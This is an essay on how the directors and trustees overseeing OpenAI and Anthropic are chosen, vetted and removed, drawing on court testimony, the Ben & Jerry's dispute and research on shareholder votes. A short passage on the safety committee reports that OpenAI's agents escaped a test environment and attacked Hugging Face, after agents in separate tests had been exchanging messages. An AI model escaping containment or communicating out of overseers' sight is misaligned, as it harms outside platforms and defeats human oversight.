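The Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the value of its shares in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion. It will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The money would go to charity, not the directors, but a director who delayed a profitable model might still cut the Foundation's budget for medical research. Anthropic's trust owns no such stake in Anthropic.

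Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, spent more than a year urging the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, LAist reports. That would probably have ended the overlap, but the officials settled for two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Seats on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee matter more for safety than most others. The committee can require precautions or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

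Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer and receives the same information as its directors. Only the chair has to stay off that board, so the other committee members can also be OpenAI Group directors, and they could outvote him on the committee.

The best public evidence that the committee acts as a check comes from the 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Court testimony deserves more weight than a press release, but this testimony came from the committee's own chair, and Not For Private Gain points out that the public still doesn't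 know when or why the committee used these powers.

It is also hard to tell how much the committee knows. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As early as May, staff had noticed agents from supposedly separate tests exchanging messages but had not understood the significance. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

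The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Without such staff, even a very capable director depends on what OpenAI's managers choose to report. The board resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public, so outsiders can't easily check what its members are supposed to see.

### Two bankers and a safety researcher

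The OpenAI Foundation added three directors in 2026. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company in July. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people. In its announcement, the Foundation also mentioned their philanthropy and their record of leading large institutions through technological change.

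Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for a board that has to decide how much danger to accept. The announcement mentions no background in AI safety for either man. Both run large banks, and Vince also serves on the boards of a hospital and an arts centre. Since the two OpenAI boards have nearly the same members, serving on both may take less time than two separate directorships, but it still adds a lot to a chief executive's job.

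Nubank and BNY are both important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and the campaign Not For Private Gain says this may create conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention these ties when it announced the appointments.

How much the ties matter depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published. A bank has good reasons to want reliable models, so its chief executive might push for more testing. He might also want a low price or early access to a new product, and he would be in an awkward position if the board had to withdraw a model that his staff relied on. A vetter could reasonably dismiss the problem if BNY spends very little on OpenAI's services, but Vince would probably have to stay out of some decisions if the bank has rebuilt its operations around them.

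Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September. He is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, but as a Foundation director he can vote on who sits on that board.

Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. By Delaware's account, the Foundation needed at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano clearly counts as the second. California's memorandum instead refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is its abbreviation for the nonprofit). If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify.

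OpenAI seems to have expected an existing director to change roles, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. That director would have lost a vote at OpenAI Group. By recruiting Christiano, OpenAI met the target without anyone giving up a seat.

The looser reading is probably good enough. Both attorneys general wanted a second person without a seat at the company, and the Foundation now has one. The otherwise very critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

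The timing of Christiano's appointment has little bearing on whether he is fit for the job. The same critics think it looks like public relations, because OpenAI was facing an uproar over the Hugging Face attack, and they may be right about why OpenAI acted when it did. But the OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and a board that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less likely to make trouble. He and Kolter hold only two of the eleven votes, so they can't remove anyone without other directors' votes.

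### Which directors count as independent

Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI listed every Foundation director except Altman as independent. Critics dispute this for some directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing material from *Musk v. Altman*, reports that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner.

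The critics call these transactions a pattern of self-dealing. A vetting process should examine a director's stake in a supplier, though the stake need not make him unfit if he discloses it and stays out of the decision. The memorandum leaves the judgment on independence to OpenAI Group's own board. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the Eyes On OpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to look into the Cerebras contract. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has also asked him to assess whether the Foundation's governance guards sufficiently against conflicts of interest.

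OpenAI Group's annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. The memorandum requires a fully public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to name the directors it considers independent, explain its standard for independence and list the members of the independent committees. No such report had been found by 4 December.

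A stock market listing might lead to more disclosure. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI filed paperwork for one in June and now plans to go public in 2027. American securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to disclose significant business dealings with its directors, so the prospectus should at least include any large dealings with Nubank, BNY or Sierra.

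## Who checks the trustees and nonprofit directors?

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors decide who sits on the boards of two leading AI companies, so their fitness matters as much as that of the directors they choose. But if another body vets these trustees and Foundation directors, someone has to vet that body, and so on. In practice the chain stops at some group that nobody else vets. The people who design a company can decide which group that is and what anyone can do if its members are unfit.

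### Four ways to stop the regress

The simplest way to fill seats on a governing body is to let its members choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do this, and the lawyers who drafted the trust compared it to how hospital boards work in a piece for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees must consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing.

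The 2017 certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's nonprofit also gives the directors the exclusive right to elect and remove one another, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). This keeps investors and politicians from choosing directors, but a board that makes a bad appointment must itself recognize the mistake and vote out a colleague.

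Investors could instead have the power to remove trustees, as they did under Anthropic's original rules. They have money at stake, so they have good reason to pay attention. However, companies appoint trustees like these so that someone can resist investors.

A public official could also supervise the body. The attorneys general of California and Delaware do this for the OpenAI Foundation, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political clout to do it well. They cite their Harvard colleague Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2024 that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits adequately.

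An official can also relax the rules. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, so it probably has no comparable supervisor.

The last option is to go to court. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as children waiting to inherit, who can sue a trustee for misconduct. Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its agreement lists who may enforce it: the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These are the same parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. The agreement does not list members of the public, even those harmed by one of Anthropic's models.

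Courts also decide whether someone broke a duty, not whether they are fit to serve. In Delaware, an informed decision by a PBC director with no conflict of interest stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A director who read all the board papers but understood little of them might well meet that standard.

### The argument for letting investors remove guardians

Fried and Reiter write about mission guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors and can override investors. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests might clash sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

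The argument starts from the incentives of ordinary directors, who have reasons to care about profit because a company can pay them in shares and its investors can replace them. Nobody can write a contract that similarly rewards people for benefiting humanity, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Trustees and nonprofit directors therefore receive no reward or penalty for how well they serve the mission.

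Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, giving way to founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen but say guardians may also do too much, by taking actions that hurt both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". The harm to the mission is essential to their argument, because guardians who advance the mission at investors' expense are doing what the company set them up to do.

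One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's 2023 crisis. According to the paper, the directors acted at least partly because of safety concerns and nearly destroyed the company, but Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors remove the guardians. They expect guardians who know about the switch to avoid doing anything most investors would strongly oppose. They concede that the switch also makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one.

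### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to give the subsidiary a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors who elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could ask for one of them to be removed. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and the brand's integrity.

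The first independent directors had served on Ben & Jerry's board before the sale. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, and the directors seem to have won some of them. The directors say Unilever dropped a 2008 plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after they objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission.

Anuradha Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's board in 2018. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors wanted to stop sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location, so the licensee could not stop selling in those areas while still selling in Israel.

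At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. The company lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short time, and its chief executive announced his retirement the following year.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the Israeli licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and in the territory the directors wanted to leave. He had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his contract. The independent directors sued Unilever. In a settlement that December, later amended, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. The directors sued again in 2024, saying Unilever had broken the agreement.

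It is uncertain how much of the investors' loss the directors' decision caused. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but other causes are more likely to have contributed over a longer period. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite on the chief executive's departure mentions trouble over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried and Reiter's paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

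The claim that the directors defeated their own aim has better support, because the sales they opposed can now continue indefinitely.

### A term limit for the chair

At the end of 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served, which immediately made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. Magnum also told directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent company's two appointees.

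Magnum said the dispute over Mittal was about her fitness to serve. According to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026), Magnum said in a filing that she "no longer meets the criteria" to serve, and in a later filing it alleged serious misconduct. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of dismantling the board while claiming to prepare it for the future.

A vetter would have had legitimate questions for Mittal. In 2021 the Jerusalem Post reported that a watchdog had complained to the US tax authorities about $104,000 that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee, had paid to a nonprofit she ran. A complaint isn't proof of wrongdoing, but someone independent should look into it, and the colleagues who had elected her chair were poorly suited to do that. Term limits are also common, and nine years is not unusually short.

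But Magnum introduced the limit while the board's lawsuit against Unilever was still under way, and applied it to directors who had begun serving years earlier. Under the 2000 agreement, only the independent directors could start the removal of one of their own. Magnum got much the same result without their consent by changing the conditions for serving. It reportedly plans to appoint a new independent chair, who will choose the other independent directors.

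In January 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the new rules. Fried and Reiter argue that the episode doesn't show the directors were accountable to the owner all along, because the legality of the change is disputed and everyone had acted for over four years as though nobody could remove them. If the courts uphold the change, though, the company would have little need for a separate power to dismiss directors, because it could rewrite the criteria for fitness.

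### Would investors remove the right people?

Fried and Reiter think Unilever's trouble came from having no way to remove the directors. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article published before the board's collapse, gives almost the opposite account of the company's history, describing a structure that leaves the social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company with different motives. Magnum's actions in 2025 fit that description rather well.

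Fried and Reiter argue that most shareholders of an AI company would not act against the guardians when humanity was actually in danger. Any who were tempted to would fear public criticism or government intervention. Shareholders' power over the guardians would therefore mostly threaten those who behaved unreasonably.

This assumes that investors can recognise the danger. Suppose a new model's test results are ambiguous, and half the experts consulted think the model could help someone shut down a power grid. The guardians' directors vote for a six-month delay that will cost $10 billion. Investors can calculate the loss more easily than the danger, which is a matter of opinion. They may sincerely think the directors are being unreasonable, even though this is exactly the kind of case the company wanted outsiders on its board to handle.

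Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" from investors, but the 2023 crisis showed that this was true only on paper.

In a piece published a month after that crisis, Tallarita objected that guardians are too weak. Because AI companies need huge amounts of investment, he wrote, even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". The OpenAI board's defeat supports his argument at least as well as it supports Fried and Reiter's. If the directors had been able to enforce their decision to remove Altman, Fried and Reiter would have had to judge the case on whether OpenAI became safer without him.

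Three companies are also a very small sample, and one of them has had no public crisis. Fried and Reiter show that guardians can do too much, but not how often they do. Their examples are public disasters, while a guardian's successes may leave little public evidence. The Waterbury factory may be one such success. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested may be others, and the public learned of them only through a lawsuit.

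The worry about successors is reasonable. The people negotiating the sale of Ben & Jerry's knew who was joining its independent board in 2000, but they could not have vetted the people who would hold those seats twenty years later. Careful vetting of the first trustees at Anthropic, or of the current Foundation directors at OpenAI, likewise cannot cover their successors. Some kind of removal power can deal with people the founders never met, but it matters a great deal who holds it.

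### Anthropic after the listing

Fried and Reiter's paper appeared in May 2026, six months before Anthropic went public. They considered Anthropic much less likely than OpenAI to suffer a crisis, mainly because investors could end the trust. They predicted that a listing would dilute the founders' shareholdings and make it harder for them to stop other investors from ending the trust. But since the listing, investors have needed the consent of all seven co-founders to end it.

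The paper defines guardians as partly insulated if investors can remove them and fully insulated if not. Anthropic's investors can no longer act alone, so its trustees have moved much closer to full insulation, which Fried and Reiter warn investors about.

Some of their reasons for preferring Anthropic still hold. The trust's purposes include stockholders' financial interests, so trustees never have to ignore profit, and they elect only a majority of the board. Another protection for investors has probably disappeared. The earlier charter could require certain matters to be approved by either the director elected by preferred investors or five of the seven directors. The founders now have the deciding vote on every seat the trust doesn't fill.

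Investors can no longer act alone against Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees are no safer from the company's own leaders, since the chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders. Tallarita's warning to NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust therefore matters more than before.

He also expects public investors to have some influence, even without a decisive vote. When a safety decision hurts the business, he told NPR, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure the company. The founders and employees who could help end the trust would also see their own shares lose value. On this account, the listing moved the formal power to remove the trustees from investors to insiders, who can now see in the daily share price what the trustees' choices cost them.

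The trust and management also may not have been fully separate. Fried and Reiter name Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as one of the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026, and Chris Liddell as one of those elected by common shareholders. They cite no source for the individual names. A later account by the LessWrong writer loops lists Liddell as a trust appointee and Amodei as elected by shareholders, though Anthropic could have switched their seats in between. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's first majority on the board depended on an executive whom that majority was supposed to oversee.

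### Foundations that control companies

Self-selecting guardians also control some large and profitable companies. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, has roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey. In Denmark, foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter describe many such Danish companies as successful, citing Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's study of how these companies are governed. But they don't think the comparison should reassure OpenAI's investors.

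The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of Novo Nordisk's directors. Its first objective is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. The others are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Its grants all depend on money from Novo Nordisk, so a foundation board that damaged the business would have less to give away.

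Fried and Reiter therefore expect only minor conflicts between the foundation and other investors. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom they quote, conclude that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. The same logic applies at Hershey, where the trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school. But Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found in a 2008 study that the trust's control had costs, because trustees have their own preferences.

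Danish law adds some checks that don't depend on the foundation's goodwill. A dedicated statute governs foundations of this kind. Company directors can be liable for losses they cause intentionally or through negligence. Employees are also entitled to one board representative for every two directors shareholders elect, so if shareholders elect eight, the board could have four more whom the foundation did not choose.

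The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced much of its company's board in 2025, which shows that a foundation that answers to no investor can still act forcefully against directors. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a fairly clear basis for judging them, because a poor board eventually leads to weaker profits and smaller grants. If OpenAI's Foundation picks directors who take safety lightly, profits might rise for years before anything goes wrong, and nobody can count the accidents that careful directors prevent.

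The OpenAI Foundation partly resembles the Danish foundations because it owns a large stake in the company. Fried and Reiter expect this stake to make its directors a little less willing to give up profit, which should reassure investors but makes the Foundation a weaker check on safety. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, so the Danish experience is a poorer guide to what its trustees will do.

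## Can shareholders judge and remove unfit directors?

At most American companies, shareholders elect the board directly, with no trust or foundation involved. They elect the whole board at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. At Anthropic, they elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect.

### From nomination to removal

Shareholders vote on directors at the end of a process that the company mostly runs. A committee of the board picks the candidates, normally one for each open seat. Before the annual meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement that describes each candidate's career, other directorships, shareholding and business dealings with the company. It also lists sitting directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings.

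A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies and can't research every candidate, so it usually buys recommendations from a proxy adviser, the best known of which is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). If Ruth Halvorsen, the hypothetical airline safety chief, stood for election, an ISS analyst could read about her career and her attendance at board meetings but would not see her references.

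Shareholders can nominate a rival candidate and campaign for them, but this is expensive and few try. Maryland Smith Research's *Giving Power to the People* (2017) describes virtually all American director elections as uncontested. Shareholders can also remove a director between elections. Delaware law generally lets holders of a majority of the voting shares do this without giving a reason, though many companies make it hard to call the necessary vote.

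### What happens to a director who loses

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Shareholders who think Halvorsen unfit can withhold their votes, but even if holders of 99% of the shares do so, the other 1% can still elect her.

Under majority voting, a candidate needs more votes for than against. If Halvorsen is new to the board and 55% vote against her, she doesn't join it. A sitting director who loses stays in office under Delaware law until she resigns, shareholders remove her or someone succeeds her, so companies such as Alphabet expect her to offer her resignation. The other directors usually decide whether to accept it, which means they make the final judgment on her fitness.

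### Whether votes discipline directors

Shareholders rarely use even this limited power. In *Electing Directors*, Cai, Garner and Walkling (2009) found, in a large sample of elections, that even poorly performing directors typically received over 90% of the votes. Of the factors they examined, only meeting attendance and ISS recommendations had much effect on the result.

A second study, *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2018), used 23,844 observations from S&P 500 companies between 2003 and 2010, each covering one director at one company in one year. Large protest votes were infrequent unless a proxy adviser had recommended against the director. Funds may be reacting to the same faults as the advisers rather than simply following their recommendations. Still, a director whose faults the advisers miss is unlikely to face a large protest vote.

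The studies differ somewhat on what follows a protest vote. *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections* reports that large protest votes rarely led to a director's departure, but that companies often dealt with the underlying complaint. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016) studied the same years across the much broader Russell 3000 index and linked dissent to departures and lesser board roles. In *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, a summary of that paper's 2019 published version, Aliuddin (2020) adds that dissent also affected directors' seats at other companies.

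Both findings can be true. If dissent doubled a director's chance of leaving from 3% to 6%, for example, 94% of directors who faced it would still stay. The effect of the vote itself is also hard to tell, because poor performance may cause a director both to lose votes and to leave.

Votes on directors have more visible effects on company policy. Cai and colleagues found that lower support for directors led to lower unexplained pay for the chief executive. It also made the chief executive more likely to leave and the company more likely to drop takeover defences. Shareholders seem to use these votes mainly to get particular problems fixed.

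Shareholders can also recognise a badly run company. *Investor Perceptions of Board Performance* compared approval votes with how the share price moved when a company later announced a change of management. The price reacted more favourably where approval had been low, which suggests the dissenting investors had been right about the management. But the share price measures what the company is worth to investors, and a director can be good for the share price and careless about safety.

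Investors sometimes vote on wider concerns. Aggarwal and Dahiya (2024), in *Why Do Investors Vote Against Corporate Directors*, found more dissent when institutions publicly gave climate risk or board diversity as a reason for opposing a director. A large pension fund could do the same over AI safety, but it would have trouble deciding whom to oppose. Proxy statements can show that a director missed meetings, but not whether the director understood the results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

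### Anthropic's three other seats

Most of that research concerns ordinary listed companies, where a large enough protest vote could in theory defeat a director. At Anthropic, the founders can prevent this. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's reading of the prospectus drafts, notes that the first draft contained no special share for founders. A later draft added the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote.

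The Class F share's vote count adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry 10 billion votes, Class F carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F vote rises to about 12.05 billion. New investors can therefore dilute the founders' financial stake without reducing their control.

Class A holders together therefore have 49.9% of the votes, and outsiders have less because the founders own Class A shares too. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each founder, about 1.7 billion in all. The Tech Portal put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. On those figures, the founders' Class A shares add at least six percentage points to their 50.1%, leaving everyone else with under 44%. This is a rough estimate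 because some of the listed holdings are options and other awards that may not carry votes yet.

Whether directors are elected by plurality or majority vote makes little difference here, since the founders' side wins under either rule. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the prospectus warns investors that removing directors by shareholder vote will be harder.

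The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to vote the share. So four people can fill three seats on the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those seats, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Both are members of Founder LLC, and if its rules let members vote on their own seats, they need the votes of only two of the other five founders to stay on the board. Four of those five would have to agree to remove either Amodei against the wishes of both. The trust could still elect directors willing to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would keep his board seat.

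Of the three seats, only the third could go to an outsider, and shareholders might have the most to contribute there. Large investors could suggest and vote for someone with experience of running a safety programme, though the founders could ignore them.

### When the founders disagree or leave

Founder control has one important exception. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that when the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A votes in proportion, provided enough Class A holders take part. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a candidate, the public vote decides. If 60% of Class A votes favour the candidate, 60% of the Class F vote does too, and the candidate wins. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, so disagreement is more likely on those.

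A founder can lose their vote in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. As members leave, the number of votes needed for a majority falls from four (with six or seven members) to three (with four or five) and then to two (with three). Unless the departed founders have successors, two people could eventually control three board seats.

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. The process of ending it starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it after another 450 days, so the whole process takes about eighteen months. The Straits Times reports that the count includes founders' successors, which could delay the share's end further.

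After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors, while the trust would keep its own seats. But the board would also change to staggered terms. Reuters reports that directors would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Only about a third of the board would face election in any year, so shareholders might need three annual meetings to replace everyone they could elect. Delaware law also normally prevents shareholders from removing directors on a staggered board without cause.

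### Founder control at the other companies

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can each decide a director election alone, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do so at Alphabet if they agree. Anthropic's seven founders have a smaller majority than Zuckerberg or Musk, but four of the seven have to agree on how to use it. That makes one founder's bad judgment less dangerous, although the founders are close colleagues and so not fully independent of one another.

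Founders' votes also make it hard to tell from the results how much other shareholders object to a director. If every other shareholder at Meta voted against a director, Zuckerberg's votes would still give the director about 60.6% of the vote. At SpaceX, Musk's votes would give the director over 80%, which at a company without a controlling founder would look like an ordinary protest vote.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, has proposed a partial remedy. Manifest's *CII calls for legislation to enhance transparency of multi-class voting* (2025) reports that CII asked Congress to make companies with multiple share classes publish the voting results for each class separately. Separate results wouldn't change who won, but they would show outsiders when most ordinary investors had opposed a director, which might embarrass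 the board into acting.

The CII wants companies to give every share one vote. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025) extended that policy to other arrangements that separate votes from ownership. CII Research and Education Fund's *Misalignment Under the Radar* gives votes that depend on the holder's identity as an example. Anthropic's Class F share is similar, because its voting weight depends on membership of a group of founders and doesn't change with their financial stake.

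The fund's paper also cites an analysis in which companies combining unequal votes with staggered boards underperformed stock market benchmarks. But Anthropic plans to have the two arrangements one after the other. Poor returns are also weak evidence about safety, and a public benefit corporation may give up some profit on purpose.

Investors can at least learn about Anthropic's founder control before they buy. The Legal 500's lawyer thinks this is the proper way to set up founder control, and expects the share price to reflect it. Changes after a listing attract lawsuits. In October 2026 Meta announced a dividend of nonvoting Class C shares, which will let Zuckerberg sell part of his financial stake without giving up votes. A stockholder soon challenged the dividend in Delaware. The Legal 500 expects Meta to do better in court than Cloudflare, whose founders sought control years after its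 listing, because Meta's charter already gave Zuckerberg the votes.

### Why shareholders might be good judges

An investor with $5 billion in a company has a strong reason to notice a negligent director, whereas Anthropic's trustees lose no money if they choose directors badly. The investor can also make the full case for removing a director to other shareholders, without persuading the director's friends on the board.

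Shareholders are also numerous, and it is harder for a company to win over thousands of funds than five trustees. This advantage shrinks if most of the funds follow the same proxy adviser. But funds can reject the advice, and one that has studied AI closely can publish its own view.

Shareholders are also further from the government than a licensing official would be. When private investors elect a director, a president has no application to delay or approval to withhold. Governments still have some influence, because public pension funds are shareholders too. Several American states ordered their funds to sell Unilever securities after the Ben & Jerry's decision on Israel.

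Shareholder activists at Meta identified a danger early. They tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. The activists may not have spoken for most investors, and nobody can know whether Meta would have acted sooner without a controlling founder.

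Shareholders can also influence a company by selling. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2025) investigated why boards respond differently to dissent from active funds, which choose their shares, and passive funds, which mostly track an index. It found support for the explanation that boards fear active funds will sell, but not for the explanation that active funds have better information.

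That threat could matter even at Anthropic, where outsiders can't win a vote. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases but has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It will probably need investors again, so it has a reason to listen if they object to a director. They could object because the director is careless or keeps delaying profitable models.

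### Who bears the harm

The main objection to leaving the choice with shareholders is that they don't bear most of the harm an AI accident could do to others. A shareholder can lose the whole investment but normally owes nothing beyond it. If a company worth $1.1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most $1.1 trillion, and other people bear the rest.

Suppose releasing a model would earn that company $50 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to others and wipes out the company. The average gain to shareholders is 99% of $50 billion minus 1% of the $1.1 trillion they would lose, or $38.5 billion. A shareholder who cares only about the value of this investment would want the release. But the average damage to others is $100 billion, twice what the company would earn if there were no accident. A director who votes against the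 release is serving the public well, but these shareholders have a financial reason to remove that director.

Real investors don't all think this way, and a delay can protect them too if it prevents lawsuits or lost customers. The example also leaves out what customers gain from the model. But it explains why investors could judge a director's competence accurately and still choose the wrong director for everyone else.

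A common reply is that many investors own shares across the whole economy. A pension fund with shares in hospitals, power companies and banks loses money if an AI system disrupts them, even if its AI shares rise. In the example, an investor who owns the same percentage of every listed company would oppose the release if more than about $3.85 trillion of the damage fell on the other companies, because the average loss on the rest of the portfolio would then exceed the $38.5 billion gain.

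Diversified investors might vote for more caution than the founders or a fund that owns only AI shares, because a risky model could also hurt their other holdings. But share prices leave out many harms, including the grief of people who lose relatives and most of what happens to people who own no shares. Some of the investors' other companies might also profit from using the model, and those profits could outweigh the expected losses elsewhere.

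Many of the most diversified shareholders are index funds, which can't easily sell one company's shares in protest. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* finds that the passive funds of the "Big Three" managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) sway boards no more than active funds outside that group, despite their large stakes. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to hold its shares, whatever their managers thought of its directors.

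## Can the public check a company's own certification?

A company can also check its own directors and publish the result. Self-certification costs little and gives no official a say over board seats. But the people who do the checking will serve on the board with the candidate, so outsiders need some way to catch a careless or dishonest check.

### How self-certification would work

The public can check a company's certification only if the company publishes its standard. Suppose the company that wants Ruth Halvorsen, the hypothetical airline safety chief, requires members of its safety committee to have run safety in a hazardous industry, to own no shares in suppliers and to sit on at most three other boards. An outsider could test her against those criteria, but "sound judgment and high integrity" would be much harder to test. OpenAI has so far not published its standard for independence,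 so outsiders cannot test its directors against it.

She then fills in a questionnaire for the nominating committee about her jobs, investments and relatives. The committee confirms her degrees and employment, searches court records and calls former colleagues.

Next, the committee's chair signs a statement of what the committee checked, what it found and how it dealt with any problem, such as Halvorsen's shares in a chip supplier. A signature gives one identifiable person a reason to be careful. Since 2002, American law has likewise required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

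The company publishes the statement but keeps the references private. It repeats the check every year, and sooner if Halvorsen changes jobs or makes a large investment. Someone outside the company must also be able to punish it for a false statement, because otherwise the public has little more reason to trust the statement than a press release.

### What listed companies must already disclose

Listed companies already do part of this under Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on what companies must tell investors. Securities Lawyer 101's *Understanding Regulation S-K Item 401* (2026) explains that a company must state which skills or experience qualify each person to serve on its particular board. The career history in a proxy statement must go back five years.

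The same rule, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400 — Management and Certain Security Holders*, requires companies to describe certain legal events from the past ten years if they are material to judging a director's ability or integrity. These include bankruptcies, criminal convictions and bans from the securities business, but not workplace complaints that ended in a private settlement.

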